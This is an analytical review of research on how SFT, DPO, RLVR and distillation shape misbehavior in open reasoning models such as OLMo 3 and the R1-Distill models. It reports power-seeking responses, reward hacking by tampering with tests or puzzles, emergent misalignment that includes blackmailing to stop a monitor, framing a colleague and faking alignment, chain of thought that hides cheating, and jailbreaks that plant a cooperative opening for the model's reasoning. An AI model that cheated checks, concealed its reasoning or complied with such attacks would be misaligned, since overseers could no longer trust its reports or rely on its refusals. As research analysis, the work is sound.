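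The lack of a reward for power-seeking doesn't explain why the rate fell. The model may have become more cautious in general. Latif and colleagues found the same pattern for harmful requests on SORRY-Bench, where the 7B Think model gave unsafe answers more often after DPO and less often after RLVR. Labeling refusals separately in the InstrumentalEval responses would show whether they account for the fall.

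### What a high score means

InstrumentalEval measures whether a model's text expresses power-seeking reasoning, and some of its prompts are close to requests for such text. In one, the model is organizing a climate conference that skeptics might disrupt. It is asked what actions it plans, including any that people might not immediately notice, and whether it would consider subtle approaches. A model that proposes covert steps may just be answering the question.

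Greater obedience probably doesn't explain the changes in the rate of bad responses, though. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the 7B Think model scored 77.9 after SFT, 75.9 after DPO and 88.2 after RLVR. Its score moved in the opposite direction from its rate of bad responses after both DPO and RLVR, although IFEval mostly tests constraints on the form of an answer.

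The wording of the prompt can affect the rate of power-seeking far more than any training stage. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) added a short instruction to the end of each InstrumentalEval prompt. With an instruction to put finishing the task first and protect its ability to act, 81.7 percent of Qwen3-30B Instruct's responses counted as power-seeking. With an instruction that forbade deception and resisting shutdown, among other things, the rate was 2.8 percent. In the base model, the rates with the same two instructions were 60.0 and 25.4 percent. For comparison, the RLVR stage changed OLMo 3 7B's rate by 26 points.

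A model with a firm aim of its own should be harder to redirect with a sentence or two, although it might also hide that aim when told to behave. Hoscilowicz therefore treats the labels as descriptions of outputs and makes no claim about intent. Alparslan and colleagues similarly caution that fewer responses about strategically appearing aligned could mean that the model reasons this way less often, or only that it is less likely to write such reasoning down. Distinguishing the two would require examining the model's internal activations as well as its text.

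## Does cheating on tests begin in reinforcement learning or before it?

In RLVR, a model earns its reward whenever the checking program accepts its answer, even if the answer doesn't solve the problem. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write code that passes some tests can copy the expected results into its code or change the tests. RLVR can reward such cheating, but it can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally, so the first cheats may come from an earlier stage.

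### Released models cheat more after reinforcement learning

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open-weight models from before and after reasoning training, in eight settings that reward cheating. In one setting, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, one of the tests for a coding problem passes only if the code returns a wrong answer. In all four pairs, the model cheated more after reasoning training, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. On average, the rate of cheating roughly quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43 percent in the others.

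The smallest rise, 32 percent, was in OLMo 3 32B Think. This pair compares the SFT checkpoint with the final model, so the change includes the effects of both DPO and RLVR. Testing the public DPO checkpoint would separate them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues think the rise was small because the SFT checkpoint had already learned from the reasoning of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which were trained with reinforcement learning. If so, OLMo 3 may have acquired some of its tendency to cheat through SFT. Greater skill may also explain part of the rise in all four pairs, since the earlier models often made too little progress in the harder settings to be able to cheat.

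In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training relied mainly on SFT, cheated in 0.4 to 0.8 percent of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning and no SFT, cheated in 12 to 16 percent. This suggests that reinforcement learning can produce cheating without SFT, although the two models differ in their whole post-training, not just in one step.

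### A task with a checked reward and a true reward

To find where cheating starts, researchers need to control both training stages and count cheats exactly. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small task for this purpose. The model must combine a few numbers with basic arithmetic, using each once, to reach a target. It receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both.

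Every response gets two scores. The checked reward, $R_{\text{checked}}$, is 1 if the returned test accepts the returned answer. The true reward, $R_{\text{true}}$, is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle under the original rules. A response counts as cheating when

$$
R_{\text{checked}} = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad R_{\text{true}} = 0
$$

Training uses the checked reward and a small reward for correct formatting. The researchers use the true reward only to measure the result.

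The goal of one puzzle is to make 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. It has a solution, 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10, but two of the trained models missed it. One changed the target to 175, which it could reach, and the other rewrote the test to accept any answer.

### What 1.2 percent of the SFT data did

Khalifa and colleagues first applied RLVR directly to eight released models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles even though cheating would have earned the same reward.

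The researchers then added an SFT stage. They collected about 16,000 responses from a teacher model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Developers often filter this way, but the filter can't remove responses that pass by cheating. The teacher had sometimes cheated when it found no solution, and about 1.2 percent of the kept responses (roughly 190) contained such cheating.

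After SFT on these data, the models still almost never cheated. During RLVR, several that had not previously learned to cheat began to do so, some within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B reached a cheating rate of 96.3 percent in the final evaluation with greedy decoding, and 85.0 percent with sampling at a temperature of 1. Its true reward fell as cheating replaced honest solutions. Qwen3-8B behaved similarly, while Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated, and Khalifa and colleagues could not determine why.

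To test whether the cheating examples were responsible, they removed them, repeated SFT on Qwen2.5-7B and ran the same RLVR.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Cheating before RLVR | Cheating after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| No added SFT | near 0 | near 0 |
| SFT with 1.2% cheating examples | near 0 | 96% |
| SFT with those examples removed | near 0 | near 0 |

The 96-point rise in cheating depended on both SFT and RLVR. Without the cheating examples in SFT, the same RLVR run had almost no effect on cheating. Looking only at the checkpoints would lead us to attribute the entire rise to RLVR, because the stage effect of SFT is about zero. Since the two stages interact, dividing the 96 points between them would make little sense.

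The way RLVR samples answers helps explain the interaction. Each step in this experiment covers 32 problems with eight attempts each, so the first 100 steps include 25,600 attempts. In those steps, a model that cheats once in a thousand attempts would cheat about 26 times, while one that cheats once in a million would have less than a 3 percent chance of cheating even once, although both rates would look like zero in an ordinary test.

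A rare cheat can also get the large advantage of a lone success if the other seven attempts fail without cheating, but it gets no advantage if they all succeed. RLVR therefore encourages cheating most on problems the model can't yet solve, which is also where the teacher cheated.

### Does the share or the number of cheating examples matter?

Some of the smaller models might have resisted because their data contained too few cheats. Khalifa and colleagues therefore trained three 3B models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were cheats. They replaced honest examples with cheating ones so that the amount of training stayed the same.

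| Model | Cheating after RLVR, 5% of examples | Cheating after RLVR, 10% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | about 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | about 45–52% |

A larger share of cheating examples made cheating start earlier in all three models and raised the final rate in the two Qwen models. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share is what matters. This experiment alone can't show that, because the size of the set was fixed, so the number of cheating examples rose with the share, from 100 to 400.

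Comparing it with the first experiment gives better support. Llama 3.2 3B stayed below 20 percent after training on about 190 cheating examples among 15,599, but reached about 80 percent after training on only 100 among 2,000, where they made up a larger share of the data. The larger set also gave the model more practice at solving puzzles honestly, which may have left it fewer occasions to cheat.

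Qwen2.5-3B cheated about 60 percent of the time when it went through RLVR without added SFT, but about 19 percent of the time after SFT on data that were 95 percent honest. SFT may have reduced cheating in this model by teaching it to solve more puzzles. The two figures come from different measurements, so the comparison is rough.

### SFT also affects how a model cheats

When Qwen2.5-7B cheated after SFT and RLVR, it almost always tampered with the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which had only RLVR, always changed the puzzle instead. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the SFT examples taught the model a particular way to cheat as well as a readiness to do it. The models also differ in size, so it would be better to compare RLVR with and without SFT on the same model.

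The cheating carried over to ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, a judge model flagged solutions that passed the visible tests by copying the expected results. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 3 percent before training to 38 percent after RLVR. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3 percent after SFT and rose to 17 percent after RLVR. The models cheated differently than they had in training, so they had learned more than one specific method.

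In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), reinforcement learning started from an SFT checkpoint that already cheated often. After 320 sampled responses, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 56.2 to 97.8 percent, and correct answers fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent of the total. All five repetitions of the run showed the same pattern.

The model that reinforcement learning starts from also affects cheating outside coding. *OPD Before RL* (2026) trained models on science questions, with a judge model scoring each answer against a list of requirements. When reinforcement learning followed SFT, the model increasingly claimed to meet the requirements without providing the content. A keyword search flagged such language in 75.2 percent of its responses, compared with 1.7 percent when reinforcement learning followed on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's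 feedback on the student's own text. After the judge regraded the flagged responses and gave no credit for mere claims, the score of the model that started from SFT fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other model's score hardly changed.

Removing visible cheats from SFT data may not always keep a model from learning to cheat. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model trained to cheat at chess generated sequences of numbers, and three student models learned to match its probabilities for those numbers. The students then cheated in 58.3 percent of chess games, compared with at most 10.9 percent for the untrained model and the controls. The teacher and students shared a base model, so it is unclear whether OLMo 3 could learn a behavior this way from teachers built on other base models.

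### When cheating spreads to other bad behavior

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The effect first appeared in models fine-tuned to write insecure code, which then gave harmful or deceptive answers to ordinary questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* describes a survey in which experts did not foresee the effect.

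SFT can teach a model to cheat without any reinforcement learning. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of cheating in harmless tasks. The models went on to cheat in new ways, and some became misaligned more broadly.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that cheating learned through reinforcement learning can lead to other misbehavior too. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that contained known loopholes. The models first learned about these loopholes from hints in the prompt or from synthetic documents. Once they had learned to cheat, they also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. But outsiders don't have Claude's weights or Anthropic's training tasks, so they can't check which parts of the process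 caused this behavior.

In March 2026, a team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a reproduction with open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, chose OLMo 3 mainly because Ai2 had released checkpoints throughout its training. This let them start from the 7B and 32B base models and add three stages of their own:

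1. They fine-tuned the base model on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and research papers, that describe three ways of cheating on coding tests.
2. They trained it on 100,000 examples from Ai2's instruction data, so that it would answer as an assistant.
3. They ran reinforcement learning on hard programming problems where all three cheats worked. The prompts didn't mention the cheats.

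They used the same settings for the last two stages in every run and trained each model twice with different random seeds. As a control, they ran the same reinforcement learning with the cheats disabled, which separates the effect of learning to cheat from that of reinforcement learning in general.

### One test drives the misalignment scores

Both OLMo 3 models learned to cheat reliably. Golechha and colleagues then gave them four tests of misalignment. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses and flagged only clear cases. The first two tests consist of questions. In the third, monitor disruption, the model can use blackmail to block the introduction of a system that would detect misalignment. In the fourth, frame colleague, the model is a trading assistant whose role will grow if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can fabricate a violation.

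| Model after RL | General questions (%) | Alignment questions (%) | Monitor disruption (%) | Frame colleague (%) | Overall score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, run 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 65 | 12.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B, run 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 39 | 10.0 |
| OLMo 3 32B, run 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9 | 25 | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3 32B, run 2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15 | 15 | 5.7 |

The "frame colleague" scenario accounts for 84 percent of the total in the first 7B run and 44 percent in the second 32B run. Its results also vary widely between runs of the same recipe, from 65 to 39 percent at 7B. The overall scores are therefore weaker evidence of broad misalignment than they appear, because a model that frames a colleague in one scenario may behave well in most others.

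The overall scores equal the sum of the four test scores divided by six, apparently because two tests that the researchers dropped still count as zeros. Dividing by four would make the scores 1.5 times as high, or 19.3 percent for the first 7B run and 9.4 percent for the first 32B run. The mistake doesn't affect comparisons between models scored on the same tests.

The comparison with the control is clearer evidence at 32B, where the overall score rose significantly. At 7B, the control also became more misaligned, so it is less certain how much learning to cheat contributed. For comparison, fine-tuning OLMo 3 32B on insecure code, as in the original experiments, raised its overall score by about 4 points.

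Golechha and colleagues also trained Ai2's released Instruct-SFT checkpoints without the documents. The prompt described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, but the models learned to cheat anyway. The highest overall misalignment scores among these runs were 4.0 and 4.3 percent at 7B and 6.4 percent at 32B. Some misalignment therefore appeared without the documents, though the 7B model scored much higher with them. The 32B model scored about the same either way.

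### The documents raised misalignment before any RL

In OLMo 3 32B, the overall misalignment score rose significantly before reinforcement learning began. The rise came from a training stage that only described cheating, before the model had earned any reward for it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B showed a similar rise, but OLMo 3 7B and GPT-OSS 20B did not.

The documents had much less effect on cheating. They taught the models about the loopholes, which came up in 25 to 30 percent of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0 to 7 percent before. But without hints, the models still cheated very rarely. Similarly, the cheating rate in Countdown-Code was near zero after SFT, which was enough for RLVR to increase it.

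It is unclear whether Golechha and colleagues compared the trained OLMo 3 32B with the raw base model. If they did, the instruction data could have contributed to the rise by improving the model's ability to carry out a plan. Training a version on the instruction data without the documents would settle this. The objection is weaker for GPT-OSS 120B, which was already a finished assistant.

Anthropic's documents had not raised misalignment before reinforcement learning, but this may not conflict with AISI's result. Jose and Stastny (2026) point out in *Shallow Beliefs* that Anthropic avoided a rise in misalignment by using a particular set of documents that made up only 1 percent of the training mix. AISI trained on the synthetic documents alone.

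Jose and Stastny also tested documents that present cheating as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 of them, and the model came to speak well of reward hacking. But it also became more misaligned on the monitor disruption test before any reinforcement learning, and mixing in more ordinary text didn't prevent this.

They then used reinforcement learning to teach models to cheat, with several runs for each condition. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where the loopholes were closed. On a scale from 0 to 1, final misalignment was between 0.25 and 0.36 in runs without the documents and between 0.37 and 0.55 in runs with them ($p = 0.008$). So the documents made misalignment worse even though they had changed the model's stated opinion in the intended direction.

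Telling the model in its reinforcement learning prompts that cheating was acceptable worked much better. These models cheated just as much but stayed about as aligned as models that never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues got less clear results with the same method on OLMo 3 7B.

### A KL penalty went with less faithful reasoning

Golechha and colleagues noticed that some models worked on an honest solution in their chain of thought and then cheated in the answer. This happened more often when training included a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. In a June 2026 follow-up, UK AISI found the same difference in three pairs of runs on OLMo 3 32B. With Qwen2.5-32B, about 70 percent of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty, and nearly all of it was unfaithful with the penalty.

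The likely reason is that the starting model reasons about solving problems honestly, so text about cheating counts as drift from that model. If the model can cheat without first writing about it, dropping that text lowers the KL penalty without reducing the reward. Applying the penalty only to the answer roughly halved the problem. Ai2 used no KL penalty in OLMo 3's RLVR, so the penalty can't explain why the released Think models sometimes conceal a planted hint.

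The models that reasoned openly about cheating were about three times as misaligned on AISI's tests. A penalty that makes cheating harder to notice may therefore also limit how far it spreads, although AISI tested only a narrow set of cheats.

### Cheating without broad misalignment

Cheating learned through reinforcement learning doesn't always spread to other behavior. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on varied coding tasks with loopholes. They gave the models no documents or hints about the cheats, but both models found cheats and used them often. GPT-OSS frequently wrote "let's cheat" in its chain of thought before cheating.

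The cheating carried over to some new tasks, including a chess game and coding tests that no honest solution can pass. But the models often tried one idea and stopped, even when a little searching would have revealed an easy cheat. On Anthropic's six misalignment tests, both models scored about zero before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitor disruption test both before and after. Even telling the models during training that cheating was evil, and then rewarding them for cheating, didn't make them misaligned.

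Both models can become broadly misaligned, since SFT on insecure code had that effect. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the missing documents may explain the difference, because documents could teach a model to see reward hacking as a single trait of a bad character. But they also note that Anthropic and AISI both found some misalignment in models that had only prompt hints. Alternatively, varied tasks may teach a set of separate tricks, or the training may have been too short.

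"RL-only" refers only to the training Yudelson and Ivanov added. Both models had already been through their developers' post-training, so the first cheats could have come from earlier data. The models' existing safety training might also have limited the spread.

Another experiment supports that last possibility. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers and did find broad misalignment. The effect was stronger in models without safety training, a difference that did not appear in comparable SFT experiments. The study suggests that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own responses, whereas in SFT it imitates responses from elsewhere.

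### What SFT supplies and what RL amplifies

SFT can supply the first cheats, the method of cheating and ideas about what kind of model cheats. Reinforcement learning then makes the cheats that earn a reward far more common. SFT isn't always necessary, because two of the eight models in Countdown-Code learned to cheat from RLVR alone. However, pretraining or their developers' own post-training may have prepared those two models to cheat.

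What a model learns about cheaters before reinforcement learning can also affect what else changes when it learns to cheat. Jose and Stastny showed this with a harmless trait. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions mainly by their consequences. Neither the documents alone nor learning to cheat alone changed the model's answers to ethical questions much, but a model that had both gave answers based mainly on consequences much more often.

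It isn't known whether OLMo 3 learned any cheats from SFT. Researchers could search the coding examples in its public SFT data for solutions that copy expected results. They could then repeat SFT without those examples, run the same DPO and RLVR, and check whether the final model still cheats more than the SFT checkpoint.

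## Do distilled models misbehave differently from models of the same size trained by reinforcement learning?

Distillation from a stronger model and RLVR are two common ways to teach a small model to reason. A fair comparison requires training one copy of the same base model with each method and giving both copies the same test. If the starting models differ, any difference that existed before training will look like an effect of the method.

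Much safety research uses distilled models because they are small and free to download. If distillation produces its own kinds of misbehavior, findings from these models may not hold for models trained by reinforcement learning.

### Which DeepSeek and Qwen3 models are distilled

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) report in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by SFT on about 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning. The 8B version started from Llama 3.1 8B and the 7B version from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics.

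Qwen3-8B is distilled too, although its name doesn't show it. Alibaba trained it on the outputs of Qwen3-235B-A22B and on that teacher's feedback on text Qwen3-8B wrote, and skipped the reinforcement learning that the teacher went through. The other Qwen3 models below 32B are also distilled, while Qwen3-32B had both SFT and reinforcement learning. A trend across Qwen3 sizes can therefore come from training method as well as size.

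### One base model, trained both ways

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was the first broad attempt at this comparison. It sorted reasoning models into three classes: SFT followed by reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning only, and SFT only, which usually means distillation. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions from SimpleQA and 17,944 from TriviaQA from memory, and Qwen3-32B graded the answers. SimpleQA is much harder because its makers chose questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong.

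The table shows accuracy for each comparison model, then for the reasoning model.

| Training | Comparison model | Reasoning model | SimpleQA (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| SFT, then RL | Qwen3-32B, thinking off | Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
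| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-32B-Base | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-Base | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| RL only | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| RL only | Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| SFT only | Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| SFT only | Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
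| SFT only | Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| SFT only | Llama 3.3 70B | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| SFT only | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

Only Qwen2.5-32B appears in both a distilled and an RL-only version. Distillation lowered its accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on SimpleQA and 1.1 on TriviaQA, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 3.8 and 5.6 points. The gap between the two trained models is statistically significant by McNemar's test, even under the least favorable assumption about which answers differed ($p$ about 0.01 on SimpleQA and below 0.001 on TriviaQA).

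In the one matched case, the distilled model kept more of its factual accuracy. The method may not be the reason, because DeepSeek's distilled model and the DAPO model also differed in training data and amount of training. The other pairs don't settle the question. On TriviaQA, the RL-only models lost 18.5 points on average and the distilled models lost 4.0, but on SimpleQA the average losses were similar, at 2.1 points for the RL-only models and 2.6 for the distilled models.

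Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of hallucination (stating false information as fact), because a model that never finishes its reasoning scores zero too. MiMo's 30-point drop on TriviaQA is so large that it may partly reflect failures to give a usable answer.

### Does combining SFT and reinforcement learning help?

All four models that had SFT followed by reinforcement learning were more accurate than their comparison models, and Yao and colleagues conclude that the full sequence tends to reduce hallucination. But three of the four comparisons don't use the model that training started from:

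- DeepSeek trained R1 from the base version of V3. That version was too expensive to run, so the researchers used the finished V3, which had its own post-training.
- The two Qwen3-32B results come from the same weights, with thinking on and off. They show what reasoning does at run time and nothing about training.
- GLM-4-9B is a finished assistant, because its developer hadn't released the base model behind GLM-4-Z1-9B.

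That leaves GLM-4-32B, which gained 0.6 points on SimpleQA and 2.7 on TriviaQA. Only the TriviaQA gain is clearly more than chance. The study has no distilled-only or RL-only version of GLM-4-32B, so we can't tell whether either stage alone would have done worse.

The DeepSeek result also reverses on longer answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that two reasoning models, R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, made significantly more false statements than V3 and Qwen2.5-32B, respectively, on all six tests that ask for long factual responses. QwQ's statements were correct 38.3 percent of the time, against 51.4 percent for Qwen2.5. QwQ's responses were more detailed, which gave it more chances to be wrong, but R1's were less detailed than V3's and still less accurate.

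*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) attributes such errors to reinforcement learning, but its comparison can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of distillation. It groups the R1-Distill models with models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning because they reason in a similar style, although they were never trained that way. It also compares them with Qwen's and Meta's own post-trained assistants instead of the models DeepSeek fine-tuned to make them.

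### Repeated flaws and mismatched answers

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower accuracy of models trained by only one method. In flaw repetition, the model keeps rewording the same mistaken reasoning, sometimes until it runs out of space. DeepMath-Zero did this when asked for a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, repeating one invented quotation without giving an answer. In a think-answer mismatch, the final answer contradicts the reasoning. A distilled model concluded in its chain of thought that Freddie Keppard founded a jazz band, then named Fred Hager in its answer.

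The researchers had Qwen3-32B look for both problems in the wrong answers of one model from each class.

| Model | Flaw repetition, SimpleQA / TriviaQA (%) | Mismatch, SimpleQA / TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B (SFT, then RL) | 5.6 / 5.8 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| DeepMath-Zero (RL only) | 17.8 / 14.7 | 4.6 / 4.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (SFT only) | 9.7 / 17.9 | 1.0 / 1.7 |

The distillation-only and RL-only models both repeated flawed reasoning more often than GLM-4-Z1-32B, but only the RL-only model had many mismatches. The distilled model's size is uncertain because it appears as 32B in the paper's text and 7B in its results. If it is 7B, size alone could explain some of its repetition.

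These two problems can't be the whole explanation, because at least three quarters of each model's wrong answers showed neither. DeepMath-Zero got 65.6 percent of the TriviaQA questions wrong, and about a fifth of those errors showed one of the two problems. Even if it had answered all of those questions correctly, it would have regained only about 12 of the 20 points it lost.

Confidence also became less reliable in both groups. Yao and colleagues asked each TriviaQA question ten times and measured confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 0.042 in DeepMath-Zero, 0.015 in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 0.073 in Qwen3-14B, but shrank by 0.026 in GLM-4-Z1-32B.

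They also checked whether large weight changes had made the models forget facts. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's weights changed about 80 times as much as DeepMath-Zero's, yet DeepMath-Zero lost far more accuracy on TriviaQA. GLM-4-Z1-32B's weights changed the most, and its accuracy rose.

### Distillation can weaken refusals

Training a model to reason from a teacher's outputs can weaken its resistance to harmful requests. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models, including several R1-Distill models and the models they came from. In one attack, they ended harmful requests with text that imitates the start of a cooperative chain of thought. On AdvBench, this attack succeeded 7.9 percent of the time against Llama 70B and 58.6 percent against its distilled version.

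The size of that increase is uncertain for two reasons. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if either the reasoning or the answer is unsafe, but the original Llama writes no separate reasoning, so it can fail only on its answer. They also name Llama 3.1 70B as the starting model, whereas Yao and colleagues name Llama 3.3 70B. If Yao and colleagues are right, the 7.9 percent comes from a related model, not the one DeepSeek started from.

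Distillation made some models easier to attack, but Li and colleagues report that it gave Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B some protection against text added to the prompt. Their detailed SORRY-Bench results include Qwen3-8B, which they list as a starting model, and DeepSeek's distilled version of it. The second attack in this table writes the cooperative opening into the model's response.

| Attack | Unsafe answers, Qwen3-8B (%) | Unsafe answers, distilled from R1 (%) | Unsafe reasoning or answer, Qwen3-8B (%) | Unsafe reasoning or answer, distilled from R1 (%) |
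|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the prompt | 12.6 | 7.5 | 16.1 | 9.0 |
| Written into the response | 17.8 | 22.5 | 36.5 | 37.3 |

The direction of the change depends on the attack, so the paper's conclusion that distillation causes "a systematic degradation of safety alignment" is too broad. Qwen3-8B is itself distilled, so this is more a comparison of two teachers than a test of distillation.

The starting model probably matters a great deal. Llama 70B was already a finished assistant that had learned to refuse, so distillation could make it refuse less. Qwen2.5-32B was a base model, which could learn some refusals from R1's examples.

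The same problem affects a comparison in *Beyond SFT*, where R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 0.35 for safety on questions about deception and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.91. DeepSeek built the distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not from the Instruct model. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave harmful responses to 62.6 percent of one set of prompts, compared with 14.3 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Much of the gap may therefore have existed before distillation.

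### The students missed the teacher's safety training

DeepSeek-R1's second round of reinforcement learning included safety training, in which a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts labeled safe or unsafe scored its responses. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no documentation of similar training for the R1-Distill models. These models could imitate any refusals in R1's samples, but no reward corrected the refusals they produced.

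OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the only model in the study trained directly by reinforcement learning, also had safety training in two steps. It was first trained by SFT to recall and reason about written safety rules, then given rewards from a judge model that depended partly on safety. If it refuses more reliably than the distilled models, this safety training could be the reason, and reinforcement learning on mathematics or code might not have the same effect.

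Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested how early in the reasoning each model's refusal was determined. They picked prompts where whether the model refused depended on the chain of thought it wrote, then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model continue ten times from each cut. The first few sentences largely determined the outcome in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, while in GPT-OSS-20B it was determined more gradually.

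For some prompts, the opening sentence of the reasoning was enough to determine whether the model complied. When asked about identity theft, the distilled Llama complied almost every time if its reasoning began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" commit the crime, but refused all 15 times if it began by noting that someone was asking how to commit it. The same openings had similar effects on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has a different base model but the same teacher.

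This suggests that the students learned to associate R1's typical openings with refusing or complying. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach a model to imitate deliberation without gaining much of its function. They caution that the models differ in size as well as training, so the contrast with GPT-OSS-20B can't be attributed to distillation alone. They also didn't test R1 with the same openings, which would show whether the students inherited this weakness.

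### Harmful answers after SFT and RLVR

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* provides a closer comparison of three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The researchers trained one with RLVR on mathematics. Other developers had trained the other two, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, with SFT on long reasoning examples. A classifier labeled the models' responses to five sets of harmful or sensitive prompts.

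| Prompts | Start (%) | RLVR (%) | OpenThinker, SFT (%) | s1.1, SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, mixed harms (1,000) | 9.9 | 15.7 | 27.5 | 50.3 |
| Hate speech (178) | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 20.2 |
| Physical safety (100) | 16 | 14 | 35 | 29 |
| Harmful questions (100) | 10 | 12 | 33 | 45 |
| Controversial topics (40) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 30.0 |

On most of these sets, the SFT models gave harmful responses far more often than the RLVR model. But RLVR also increased harmful responses on BeaverTails, the largest set, and the increase is significant by McNemar's test even under the least favorable assumption ($p < 0.001$). The paper's overall finding that RLVR preserves safety is based on an average over several models, including two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that became much less harmful.

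The RLVR model had also barely improved at reasoning. Its score on AIME24, a mathematics competition, rose from 13.3 to 16.7 percent, while the SFT models OpenThinker and s1.1 reached 60.0 and 53.3 percent. Training that changes a model's abilities so little might leave its refusals mostly intact. A fair comparison would use an RLVR model that had improved as much as the SFT models.

The large difference between the two SFT models shows that the training examples also affect misbehavior. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined which part of the examples causes it. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics questions with correct solutions by Qwen3-32B. One version of the data included Qwen3-32B's full chain of thought, and the other kept only the final worked solution. They measured how often each trained model fully complied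 with harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful compliance (%) | Responses that talk themselves into complying (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| After SFT without the chain of thought | 23.3 | 31.0 |
| After SFT with the chain of thought | 53.7 | 67.3 |

Learning from the full reasoning more than doubled harmful compliance, even though nothing in the training data was harmful. The trained model often wrote in its reasoning that a request might be "for educational purposes" and then answered it. Compliance also rose more with the full reasoning in Qwen3-8B-Base and InternLM2.5-20B-Base. Ren and colleagues suggest that long reasoning teaches the model to keep working around obstacles, and that it comes to treat its own refusal as one of them.

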